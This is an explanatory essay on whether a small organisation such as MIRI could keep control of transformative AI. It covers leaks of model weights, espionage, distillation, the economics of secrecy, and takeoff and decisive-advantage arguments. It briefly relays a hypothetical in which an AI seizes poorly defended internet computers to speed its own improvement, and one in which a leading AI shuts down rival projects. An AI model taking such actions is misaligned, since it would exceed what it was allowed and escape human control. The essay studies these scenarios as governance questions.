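# Whether a small organisation can govern a transformative technology when information spreads

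## What it takes to govern a transformative technology

A transformative technology is one whose effects would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, or larger. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the leading candidate. People have argued since at least 2007 about whether a small organisation could govern one. That year, a critic warned the Singularity Institute that it could not keep control of what it hoped to build. The institute, a Californian charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted the first very capable AI to be safe.

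A small organisation here means one with far less money, staff, security and legal power than the rivals or states that want what it has. A university group is small compared with Google, which is itself small compared with the United States government. Size matters because of diffusion, the spread of a capability from those who first have it to others, whether by publication, copying, theft, staff moves or rediscovery.

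### Four abilities

To govern a transformative technology, an organisation has to build it or get hold of it early, and keep others from getting it, at least for a while. It also has to decide how people use the technology and stay independent of stronger actors who would rather make those decisions themselves.

The cost of building AI depends on what makes it difficult. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gives the Singularity Institute's view that AI is probably "primarily a software problem that will require new insight". If so, a few exceptional people might build it first on a modest budget. The institute guessed in early 2011 that a project to build safe AI could cost several million dollars a year once the groundwork and the team were in place, according to Karnofsky's (2011) notes for the charity evaluator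 GiveWell.

The AI that companies now build costs far more. Anthropic, one of the leading AI laboratories, spent $14.4 billion more on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, a report on the company's stock-market filing, gives the rise as 329 per cent, which implies a nine-month total of about $19 billion. A new insight could still make AI far cheaper and revive the 2010 view, but an organisation without billions has to bet on finding one.

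Containment means keeping a capability in chosen hands, either permanently or for a limited time. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) considered temporary containment. He imagined a military leader who accepts that each discovery will eventually leak and tries to stay a few steps ahead. Bostrom suggested that this strategy might fail because leaks could speed up as the gap widens. Neither side could then keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond the enemy's level, and the leader's haste would only hurry both sides towards more destructive weapons. Bostrom raised this as a possibility, without measurements. Researchers have since measured the lag in AI, which is the time between the first actor reaching a capability and another actor reaching it.

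The value of a lag depends on what the leader can do before rivals catch up. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that the first AI with humanlike research abilities might make itself vastly more intelligent, possibly faster than researchers and policymakers could develop safety measures. In that case, a lead of a few months could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate all rivals. If AI improves gradually, the same lead provides little more than a head start.

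Controlling how a technology is used requires that the technology does what its holder intends and that users do only what the holder permits. The Singularity Institute worked mainly on the first, technical requirement, aiming to design an AI whose benevolent motives would stay stable while it rewrote itself. To make users comply, a state has laws, courts and police. A private organisation has contracts and the power to cut off customers, but it can cut them off only while the technology runs on machines it controls.

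Governments are the most obvious threat to a small organisation's independence, but donors, customers and suppliers can also be more powerful than it is. The institute told Karnofsky that it had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. A donor who gives that much can change a charity's plans without any legal power, because he can stop giving. Capture occurs when a more powerful actor gains control over the technology or the organisation that built it.

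These abilities can conflict, and the same conversation contains an example. Karnofsky saw little in the institute's record that impressed him, and he suggested that it develop and sell innovations in harmless areas such as speech recognition or translation, which would have brought in money and allies. The institute answered that spreading knowledge useful for building general AI could be dangerous and could work directly against its mission. Karnofsky doubted that the risks outweighed the benefits. The institute disagreed but said it might change its mind. Secrecy left it with little to show donors, while publication might have helped less careful AI developers.

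### One AI model, from training to release

Suppose a laboratory builds a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, that finds security holes in software better than any human team. Its users could fix the holes in the world's software or exploit them.

The model starts as a very large set of random numbers, which training adjusts. A program gives the model a stretch of text or code, the model predicts what comes next, and the program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. After training on an enormous amount of text, the model can write code and reason about it. Further training rewards it for finding real flaws and for refusing to help people who seem to want to exploit them.

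Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone who has those files and enough chips can run the model. The chips and computing time are usually called compute. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, in explaining where Anthropic's money goes, notes that a laboratory needs compute both to train its model and to run it for customers. Serving millions of customers is expensive, but running a single copy takes far less compute than training did, so a thief who takes the weights avoids the largest expense, which is training the model.

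The laboratory also has to choose how to let people use the bug-finder. Under structured access, it keeps the weights and customers send requests to its computers over the internet. It can monitor those requests, refuse some of them and shut the service down. It could instead make the model open-weight by posting the weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model in private, adapt it and train it to stop refusing requests. The laboratory can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, even if it later removes the download page.

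### What can spread, and how easily

The easiest thing for a rival to learn is that such a model is possible, since one public demonstration is enough to show it. Bostrom gave the example of the nuclear bomb, where merely showing that it works can make others more likely to try to build one and succeed. He called this an idea hazard, because a capable developer can work out the details alone, and distinguished it from a data hazard, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The laboratory can hardly sell its bug-finder while hiding that it exists. Concealment may not help anyway, because a rival who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable.

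Anyone can read published ideas, though a rival still has to make them work. Bostrom thought that drawing attention to the most potent public ideas could do further harm, because an adversary would otherwise have to search through a vast number of possibilities. If the laboratory mentions in a talk that one particular training method made all the difference, it saves its competitors months, even if the method was already public.

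Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. Some are short enough to fit on a page, so a researcher who changes employer can carry them in her head. Firms try to prevent this with non-disclosure agreements and pay that discourages people from leaving, both of which Bostrom lists as ordinary business defences. Neither measure stops a competent rival from discovering the same method independently.

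Code copies perfectly and in seconds, but the laboratory's code may depend on its particular machines and on the habits of the people who wrote it. Weights also copy perfectly and need much less explanation, but they are bulkier. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. A security team can at least look for a transfer of that size.

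A rival can also gain some of the bug-finder's abilities without stealing anything. It can ask the bug-finder many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. This resembles reverse-engineering a product, which Bostrom counted among the normal ways firms learn from each other. Structured access protects the weights against copying, but customers still have to see the answers, and a rival can train on those.

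Tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and can't get from documents, spreads much more slowly than written knowledge. One example is a sense of which odd signs in a training run are harmless and which mean that weeks of computing are being wasted. A rival who wants this knowledge usually has to hire the people who have it, perhaps a whole team. Bostrom noted that competitors may also imitate a firm's processes and organisational structure, which transmit knowledge that nobody wrote down.

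Chips cannot be copied like files, so a rival has to make them, buy them, smuggle them or rent time on somebody else's. Renting matters more than it may seem, because United States export rules bar firms from selling the most advanced chips directly to Chinese companies but, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, do not prevent those companies from using computing power remotely.

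An organisation can therefore lose one of these things and still hold others. If the bug-finder's weights leak, a rival with chips can use the model immediately but may not know how to build the next one. If the senior researchers join the rival instead, it gets no model immediately but may build an equal one later. What "keeping control" means depends on what the organisation is trying to keep.

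### How small is small

The Singularity Institute had gross receipts of $631,794 in 2009, as its chief operating officer told Karnofsky, and was spending roughly $500,000 a year in early 2011. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, adds that the institute reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts, and that its reserves would not have covered a year of spending. The theft is weak evidence about how well anyone guards research, but it does show that a small loss can hurt an organisation of that size.

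OpenAI began on a different scale. In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, carried by the Future of Life Institute (2015), it said that its funders had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". The pledge is a poor guide to the early budget, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's non-profit listed $51 million in expenses for 2018.

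In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up what the largest technology firms (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) say they will spend this year on long-lived assets such as data centres and equipment. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates what states spend on their armed forces.

| Organisation | What the figure counts | Date or period | Amount | Source |
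|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | Gross receipts | 2009 | $631,794 | Karnofsky |
| OpenAI | Founding pledges, to be spent over an unstated number of years | December 2015 | $1 billion | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Revenue | January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Financial Express |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Planned capital spending | 2026, as of October | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |
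| United States | Military spending | 2025 | $954 billion | SIPRI |

The rows count different kinds of money, so the ratios between them are rough. Revenue in particular is not surplus, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. But the differences are so large that better accounting would hardly affect the comparison. Anthropic's revenue for nine months is more than 50,000 times what the Singularity Institute received in 2009.

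Yet Anthropic is small beside the actors in the last two rows. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives its run rate, roughly what it would earn in a year at its current pace. The four technology firms plan to spend about nine times that amount on capital projects, and the United States spends nearly twelve times as much on its military. Anthropic also depends on some of these firms. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and its partners in those arrangements include Amazon and Google.

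The government could also try to build the technology itself. The administration's defence request for fiscal 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Congress may refuse the request, but the sum is larger than Anthropic's revenue for the nine months. Money does not buy all four abilities equally well. It buys chips fairly directly but tacit knowledge only slowly, so a richer actor may find it easier to take over a laboratory than to reproduce one.

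### Four answers

Sceptics say that a small organisation cannot keep control of a transformative technology, because its results will leak, rivals will rediscover them, or a government or large firm will take them over. Others think that a small organisation can succeed if it is careful about what it reveals and gains a large enough lead to make use of it. A third group wants to put governments in charge, which they say have money, security and legal powers that no private body can match. A fourth group would let the technology spread while society builds defences against its misuse, so that nobody has to trust a single holder.

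## The case that a small organisation cannot keep control

### A warning about theft

In 2007, the blogger Michael Graham Richard published his criticism in a post called "Stealing Artificial Intelligence: A Warning for the Singularity Institute". He raised the matter again two years later on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, when readers were sending questions to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. The thread, *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009), contains Richard's summary of the post and many replies.

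Richard expected governments and other powerful organisations to notice AI after a few more breakthroughs, when a system with general, human-like abilities was almost ready. They could then spy on the researchers, steal the code and launch their own copy first, without the care needed to make it safe. He compared this with nuclear espionage, and wrote that it would be surprising if nobody tried to spy on a group building something that could overthrow every power structure in the world.

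He also argued that even if officials didn't know what to steal, rival researchers might tell them. Some of these researchers would understand the published breakthroughs and know that they were too far behind to catch up. Their best chance of getting there first might be to persuade an intelligence agency to steal the code for them.

The harm depends on when the theft happens. Yudkowsky later recorded answers to thirty of the thread's questions, and a commenter on *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky: Video Answers* (2010) asked why he would say so little about his progress. The commenter reasoned that an altruist should be pleased if someone stole his work and finished a provably safe AI first. Richard's thief, however, arrives before anyone has proved the program safe, and takes a version that works well enough to run but may not be safe. The commenter also saw a version of this problem,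 since unfinished safety work might reveal ideas that help people build an unsafe AI.

Richard's question was not among the thirty, but in answer to another, Yudkowsky said that if the understanding of AI spread widely enough, somebody would throw together a simpler AI, built to lower standards, that would destroy the world. He wanted to keep that understanding within a group small enough to have no defectors. He and Richard therefore agreed about how much damage a leak could do, but Richard worried that a small group could not prevent one.

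### The gap between capable and safe

A later exchange on LessWrong, after the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave Richard's worry a firmer basis. A critic argued that a team must get most of the way to building general AI before it can start on many of the safety problems, and that those problems take a long time to solve compared with the remaining work on capabilities. Meanwhile, the team holds knowledge that others could use to build a dangerous AI, but cannot yet build a safe one itself. The critic added that MIRI could not hide because it raised money from the public, and asked what would stop someone from stealing or leaking its unpublished results.

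MIRI's side replied that researchers could start on some of the safety problems immediately. For secrecy, MIRI would presumably use the kind of security that had "mostly worked" for the Manhattan Project and for secret projects at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. MIRI's side conceded that theft was a big worry, and added that a single donor could discreetly fund some versions of the team.

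The critic thought that the economics of information security greatly favoured the attacker, so MIRI would have to spend much more than whoever wanted its secrets. The critic gave no figures, but a familiar reason to believe this is that an attacker needs to find only one way in that the defender has failed to close. If the claim is even roughly right, a small organisation would struggle to keep its secrets, because it can't outspend the actors it needs to keep out. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project even though it had the resources of a government at war.

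Hiding would also have drawbacks. A secret team would find it hard to recruit talented people, and one donor might not be able to pay for enough of them. With fewer people checking for errors, the team would be more likely to build an unsafe AI by accident. Most researchers interested in general AI probably knew of Yudkowsky already, so a hidden team would have to replace him.

The critic added that MIRI was making its own problem worse. MIRI was then working on decision theory, which concerns how an agent should choose, and logical uncertainty, which concerns how to reason about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out. The critic thought that solving either problem would bring general AI closer.

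Much of this case depends on the claim that capabilities have to come before safety. If researchers could solve the hardest safety problems first, and in public, they would have little to keep secret. MIRI's side believed this was possible for some of the problems, but neither side could show how many.

### A few people against everyone else

Some critics thought that a small group would never develop anything worth stealing. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a 2013 LessWrong post, began with puzzlement that Yudkowsky expected a body like MIRI to have a good chance of beating Google or the United States Department of Defense to human-level AI. Yudkowsky had said in a 2011 debate that the problem needed bright researchers with the freedom to think, and that governments had been tremendously bad at providing this.

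The post attributed his confidence partly to the common human error of crediting scientific progress to lone geniuses. People may make this error because one person often was responsible for a major achievement in a small band of hunter-gatherers. Some people think Einstein invented the atomic bomb, for example. He published the equivalence of mass and energy in 1905, but the bomb took much more physics and a Manhattan Project of more than 100,000 people. Thomas Edison, also seen as a lone genius, ran an industrial research laboratory with a large staff.

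The growth of collaboration in science supports the same conclusion. Nobel committees share prizes more often than they used to, and their limit of three winners can exclude most of the people who did the work, as it did for the Higgs boson. Single-author papers have become rare. Some researchers may be adding names to raise their citation counts, but philosophers have the same incentive and their author lists have not grown dramatically.

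This is good evidence that large scientific projects need many people to finish them. It is weaker evidence about who will have the crucial idea, and Yudkowsky's hopes rested on an idea. He also argued that adding researchers achieves surprisingly little, because the number of scientists had grown vastly since 1970 while progress had, in his judgement, stayed at about the same pace. The post accepted that twice as many researchers rarely solve a problem in half the time. But it attributed the steady pace to problems getting harder, so that a field needs more people just to keep progressing at the same rate. If so, a team that stays small will fall further behind every decade.

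Commenters had already discussed the question in the 2009 thread. Johnicholas wrote that a few people can rarely out-innovate everyone else, and that the institute was probably developing AI more slowly than the rest of the world. Alyssavance replied that start-ups with one to five people routinely beat much larger competitors in narrow fields. Four people had built and run Reddit, and Google, with 20,000 employees, had not crushed them. Google itself had been small in 1998. A third commenter, who ran a start-up, said a large corporation had recently edged out the company.

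The start-up examples are less helpful to a small organisation than they look. Reddit's founders sold it to the publisher Condé Nast in 2006, and Google beat its larger rivals by outgrowing them. A founder can count either result as a success, but an organisation that wants to decide how people use a technology can't sell itself. If it grows as Google did, it will need investors, who may want a say in those decisions.

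Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, conceded much of the point in a comment on the 2013 post. He doubted that the most likely good outcome involved MIRI building most of a safe AI itself. In that outcome, MIRI would do research that was safe to publish, so that more of it was available when general AI came close. But if general AI arrived surprisingly soon, say within 20 years, he thought MIRI and a few allied groups might be "our only shot at winning".

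Another comment on the post suggested that the larger side's easiest path to winning was probably to use its staff and computing power to build a "Kludge AI", an assembly of specialised parts and general learning methods that nobody understood deeply. The commenter thought that Google's co-founder Larry Page was already trying this and would fail, but that China, Google, the National Security Agency or the bank Goldman Sachs might well succeed with the computers and researchers of 35 years later. In the commenter's view, a small group's best hope was to recruit people with rare philosophical skill, which large organisations did not know how to recognise.

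Large companies did come to lead the field by spending heavily on computing, and it took them much less than 35 years. Small groups may still have insights that the companies lack, but they have not used those insights to build a competing model.

### The price of secrecy

A small organisation might try to make up for its size by keeping its best ideas secret. After attending one of the institute's conferences, Katja Grace, who later co-founded the forecasting group AI Impacts, argued that secrecy would usually slow the organisation down.

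Grace asked how one group could become more powerful than everyone else combined. She argued that it would need either one enormous jump or slightly faster growth kept up for a very long time. Nobody grows faster than everyone else for that long by luck, so the cause would have to be an innovation that nobody else could approach, which would itself be an enormous jump. Grace could find no human invention that had produced a jump that large. Humans did become far more powerful than other species, but species share almost no useful information with each other, while people share a great deal.

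Her best example is writing. An inventor who kept it secret could have read only his own notes, and would soon have known far less than people who shared a writing system and could read each other's. Someone who foresaw writing might still have expected its inventor to gain a superhuman memory, collect all the world's knowledge and take over.

A secretive group can reduce this disadvantage by reading what everyone else publishes, as Grace acknowledged. But it still misses the improvements other people would have made to its ideas, and software in particular gets better through use. Johnicholas had the same disadvantage in mind when he told participants in the 2009 thread to weigh the danger of theft against the danger that insularity would slow innovation.

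The economist Robin Hanson had taken a similar position in a long exchange of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson expected AI projects that shared standards and parts to outgrow a project that kept to itself. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to improve itself could give its project a sudden lead before sharing made any difference. Grace agreed that if an AI needed only a few days to become as productive as the rest of the world, it would not matter that others were close behind, but she had heard no good evidence that this was likely.

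Some developers now lose less by keeping secrets than Grace supposed. Under structured access, a company can learn from the complaints of millions of users without publishing its weights or methods. A hidden team can't do this because it has no customers. A small organisation may not be able to afford the computing power.

### The argument in steps

Richard wrote about theft, the lone-genius post about losing a race, and Grace and Hanson about the difficulty of getting ahead at all. Put together, their points make an argument that is stronger than any one of them:

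1. To govern a transformative technology, an organisation must keep control of it from the time it becomes dangerous until the organisation can use it safely.
2. The organisation loses control if a rival independently builds an equivalent before then (overtaking).
3. It loses control if someone able to use its results obtains them before then (leaking).
4. It loses control if a stronger actor takes charge of the organisation or its technology before then (takeover).
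5. A small organisation will probably suffer overtaking, leaking or takeover before then.
6. So a small organisation will probably fail to govern a transformative technology.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The fifth premise is the obvious target, but the first affects it by determining how long the organisation has to keep control. If a model is safe to use on the day it first becomes dangerous, the organisation has almost no time in which to lose control. The critic of MIRI's security thought the gap between those two points would be long.

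The argument is also only about control, and losing control need not lead to a bad outcome. A careful rival might overtake the organisation and do everything it would have done. Muehlhauser's plan for MIRI accepted this from the start, since it aimed to help whoever built general AI make it safe. The six steps also don't imply that a government or a large company would do better, because they too can leak information and lose races.

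The fifth premise is easier to defend than it looks, because one failure is enough for the organisation to lose control. Suppose that overtaking, leaking and takeover each have an independent 40 per cent chance of happening. The chance of escaping all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, which leaves a 78 per cent chance of at least one failure. The organisation would probably lose control even though each failure is less likely than not. At 20 per cent each, the chance of at least one failure is still 49 per cent. These numbers are illustrations, and someone who thinks the organisation can keep control could reasonably start with lower ones.

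The assumption that the three failures are independent is doubtful, and correcting it could raise or lower the estimated chance of failure. Leaking and takeover both become more likely once powerful people notice the organisation. When failures tend to happen together, the chance that none happens is higher. If all three always occurred together, the chance of failure would be only 40 per cent.

Overtaking has the opposite effect, because few people would bother to rob or seize a laboratory that has fallen behind. Suppose that rivals overtake the organisation 40 per cent of the time, and that everyone leaves it alone in those cases. Leaking and takeover must then each have a two-in-three chance in the remaining cases to keep their overall chances at 40 per cent. If the two are independent in those remaining cases, the organisation escapes both in only one-ninth of them, and its total chance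 of failure is about 93 per cent. The same three 40 per cent risks can therefore give a total chance of failure of 40, 78 or 93 per cent, depending on how they are related.

The way people divide up the story also affects how convincing it sounds. In Richard's original scenario, a government has to notice the project, believe in it, get into its computers and make the stolen code work. If each step has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before, there is a 24 per cent chance that all four happen. A sceptic can make failure look nearly certain by listing many ways to fail, and a defender can make any one of them look unlikely by splitting it into many steps. Most of the replies Richard received in 2009 were about the steps.

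### The replies of 2009

From his reading of the history of scientific breakthroughs, Michael Vassar, the institute's president, denied that powerful organisations would notice general AI just because it was almost ready. He thought they might notice uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, because it would probably require a huge engineering project even after the scientists had finished, whereas with general AI, he wrote, "the science IS the project".

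The commenter alyssavance added that officials would have to believe two unlikely things, that an AI could take over the world and that this particular institute could build one. The physicist Leo Szilard had kept the nuclear chain reaction secret because he saw what it could do. Without him, alyssavance thought, physics journals would probably have published it like any other new idea. Governments also overlook dangers that are much easier to see. In 2001 Warren Buffett and Ted Turner noticed how poorly Russia guarded some of its nuclear weapons, and had to start an organisation to deal with the problem. Another commenter, Jess Riedel, replied that it was easy to think of a dozen cases in which powerful organisations had noticed something important.

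This reply is out of date. The American administration, which is in dispute with Anthropic and wants its own AI infrastructure, has certainly noticed AI. Vassar's remark about uploading helps explain why. General AI turned out to need the sort of engineering project that he thought would attract attention, and companies cannot build the data centres it needs unnoticed. Officials might still overlook a small group with an unfashionable idea if it could make progress without much computing power.

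Johnicholas gave a different reason for calm, saying that the fear of having one's ideas stolen is typical of cranks. RobQ, who worked in computer security, replied that American companies faced intrusions every day from foreign governments and ordinary criminals. Vassar thought that thieves seldom took abstract ideas, and that inventors more often had trouble getting anyone to pursue theirs. He said Apple and Microsoft had taken ideas from Xerox, but Xerox had done little with them for years. Richard answered that thieves would weigh the costs and benefits very differently for general AI than for ordinary software.

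The crank reply still seems fair when applied to amateurs. Most people who worry that someone will steal their secret theory have nothing anyone wants, and in 2009 an outsider could reasonably have thought the same of the institute. But the reply hardly applies to a company with Anthropic's revenue. Vassar's distinction is also weaker now, because thieves can take model weights instead of abstract ideas.

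The thieves Richard described had to understand AI well enough to want it but not well enough to see that it was dangerous. Nick Tarleton objected, asking why people at that exact level wouldn't already have their own project, with much more money and much less care. He added that if AI began to move quickly any time soon, "we're just screwed", whether or not governments got involved.

Tarleton was largely right about the projects, at least for companies, since several large ones now build general AI themselves. But his objection was never very reassuring for a small organisation, because rivals with their own projects are less likely to steal its work but more likely to overtake it. Johnicholas's suggestion that the institute was slower than the rest of the world had the same implication. Having a project also doesn't remove the motive to steal, since a laboratory that is a few months behind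 could use stolen weights or training methods to catch up.

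## The case that a small, careful organisation can keep control

A small organisation needs to keep control only until it can use the technology safely. Defenders of small teams think this period could be short, perhaps too short for rivals to catch up or spies to learn much. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of the argument, which depends on what happens when an AI starts to improve itself.

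### Nine people and a box

In *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, a LessWrong reader asked Yudkowsky for advice for people who hoped to help save the human race. He replied that the task comes down, metaphorically, to "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement". He said that publishing papers and raising money mattered because they helped to find and support those nine people.

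He had other reasons for wanting a small team besides lack of money. He thought people pictured a Manhattan Project, or a country's worth of computers, because the problem seemed hard and they didn't understand it, and that nobody would need brute force if they had a precise theory of intelligence. He also expected a lot of money to do harm, because prestigious people who couldn't do the work would drown out the few who could.

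Yudkowsky, who feared that others would misuse his theory, was already keeping secrets. He said most of his real progress was in "things I'd rather not talk about", with the main exception of a theory of decision-making he had posted on LessWrong. When a reader asked what would happen if a meteorite killed him, he named one colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, who wasn't yet ready to replace him, and said he knew of nobody else who could. A team that small has few potential traitors, but a single death or resignation could end its work.

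In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996. He called this a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. If he was right, a team could build such a mind in a basement without buying enough chips for anyone to notice, though nobody has done so yet.

### From a small lead to a large one

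Human inventors improve their tools, but the tools don't give them better brains. An AI that could redesign itself would become a better designer and could then make further improvements. Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated this idea in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942.

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006 and its output doubled every two minutes, which left him plenty of time to stop it. He had that time only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

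For an AI, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Below 1, the AI makes a few changes to itself and stalls. Slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually, as new inventions have always done. Far above 1, the first AI to reach that level leaves everyone else behind. Yudkowsky meant the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence, and he accepted that nobody understood AI well enough to calculate its k as Fermi had calculated the reactor's.

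He did think gradual growth unlikely. In the debate with Hanson, he argued that self-improvement should "either flatline or FOOM", where FOOM means a sudden and enormous rise in ability. Smooth growth would require each improvement to make the next one harder by almost exactly the right amount. The self-modifying programs of the time all flatlined. Eurisko, for example, rewrote some of its own rules, used the new rules to make a few more changes, and then stalled.

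A program could also go from one state to the other suddenly. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that estimates its planned improvements will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or does profitable work and rents more machines, so it needs much less time. He expected another jump when an AI could do AI research as well as the people who built it.

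A sudden rise in AI capability would help a small team because the improvement would happen inside its own project. Yudkowsky listed conditions that would make such a rise local: there are few leading projects, they publish little, and their programs differ so much that one can't easily use another's improvements. If a rival started only seven days behind, the leader's AI could be advanced enough to shut it down or restrict it by the time it reached the leader's earlier position.

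Hanson's answer, that projects which trade and share will outgrow one that doesn't, assumes there is time to trade. Yudkowsky replied with an extreme case, which he himself found implausible, in which somebody finds a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds later. No rival is likely to find it in the same five seconds, and the finder gains more by "keeping mum" than by selling it for a billion dollars. The real delay between discovery and superintelligence could be anywhere from five seconds to several decades, and the case for a small team weakens as the delay grows.

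Hanson's best counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, the computer scientist who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite its long head start on one of the most powerful technologies of the century, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his tools did too little to improve the minds that designed them.

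Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could settle this with history, because no earlier inventor had been able to redesign a mind. Yudkowsky did say it would count against him "to some degree" if programmers with only partial insight pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability, while the AI itself did little of the improving. Language models developed in much this way for years, as their makers added data, computing power and better training. By 2013 Yudkowsky had also moved some way towards Hanson's view, because open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing their methods. But he expected the steepest rise to come after AI could do AI research, and the earlier record is weaker evidence about that period.

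### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument more general. It calls the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it the takeoff. Whether the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage, by which Bostrom meant complete world domination, depends on how long its lead is compared with the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts a few days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time and learn from each other.

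In Bostrom's more interesting, intermediate case, the leader starts its takeoff six months before its rival. Each project needs nine months to reach rapid self-improvement, when the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and another three months to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12. The rival starts in month 6 and reaches rapid self-improvement only in month 15. The two takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader still has three months in which nobody can match it.

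The leader would then have to decide whether to use its advantage. Bostrom thought that the people deciding might hold back because they were unsure of success or disagreed among themselves. A careful organisation seems especially likely to hesitate. Yudkowsky himself distrusted people who would abandon ordinary ethics to save the world, and guessed that teams that kept their ethics would succeed more often. The plan therefore needs scrupulous people who are willing to hold more power than any government has ever had.

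Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that even fairly gradual progress could give one project a decisive advantage. When technology advances faster, a lead of the same length represents more progress. Suppose in the twentieth century an army with a thirty-year technological lead could have defeated any opponent. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-year lead would be enough, and if it became a hundred times as fast, a lead of less than four months would be enough.

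Lags might shrink as progress accelerates, in which case the leader would gain nothing. Kokotajlo expected progress to speed up by more than lags shrank. Better software can help a spy, but a human agent still needs years to rise through a rival organisation. The leader could also learn from everything the rest of the world published while keeping its own results private. A large coalition of rivals would struggle to keep its secrets from the leader, because so many of its people might leak or sell them.

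One critic replied that a project which refuses to sell its technology gives up the sales revenue that its competitors spend on chips and further research, and still has to pay for products and ideas from the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo agreed that hoarding fails in the long run, but thought investors or a rich parent company could support a project for several years. He also agreed that a decisive advantage was significantly more likely with state involvement than for a private company acting alone. His argument therefore applies better to a rich leader than to a small one.

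### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose that capability doubles every d months and the nearest rival is L months behind. The leader has had time for L/d more doublings, so it is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a lag of four months, the factor depends heavily on the speed of progress:

| Doubling time (d) | Leader's advantage when L = 4 months | Time the leader needs to become 256 times as capable as it is now |
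|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 | 8 years |
| 4 months | 2 | 32 months |
| Half a month | 256 | 4 months |

At the slowest speed, a four-month lead puts the leader 26 per cent ahead, which might win it some customers. At the fastest, the same lead is eight doublings, which makes the leader 256 times as capable as its rivals. Fast progress also means the organisation has to keep its secrets for less time. If it needs to become 256 times as capable before it can act, it has to hide its work for eight years at the slowest speed and four months at the fastest. Few organisations could manage eight years, but four months is much more plausible.

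The formula holds only if both projects follow the same path and the rival stays exactly L months behind. It also requires a measure of capability on which doubling is meaningful, and a model that scores twice as high on a test isn't obviously twice as powerful. Nobody knows whether a lead by a factor of 2 or of 256 would be decisive. That depends on what the technology can do and how well rivals can defend themselves.

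Progress may also speed up partway. Suppose that both projects double their capability every 12 months until they reach some threshold, and every half-month after that. When the leader crosses the threshold, it is 1.26 times as capable as its rival. When the rival crosses it four months later, the leader is 256 times as capable, although the lag has not changed. Yudkowsky's seven-day lead could become valuable in the same way, but growth would have to be extremely fast. For seven days to be worth a factor of 256, capability would have to double every 21 hours.

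A full leak erases the lead, however fast capability is growing. If the rival gets the leader's current model and methods, L falls to zero and the two are equally capable (2^0 = 1). Even if capability doubled every half-month, the leader would improve by less than 1 per cent in the few hours needed to copy the weights. If the rival also has more chips, it can soon pull ahead.

Fast progress makes old secrets less useful. If capability doubles every 12 months, a month-old copy is only about 6 per cent behind the original. If it doubles every half month, the copy has a quarter of the original's capability. A small organisation that was improving quickly could therefore survive one early theft, but not a spy who sent out every new version.

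### MIRI's years of secrecy

People who worried about dangerous AI disagreed about whether to keep their research secret. The post *Snowdenizing UFAI* contrasts Yudkowsky, who suggested that MIRI keep its ideas for building general AI secret, with Ben Goertzel, founder of the open-source AI project OpenCog. Goertzel preferred total openness, even though it meant giving ideas to developers who were less careful and shared nothing in return.

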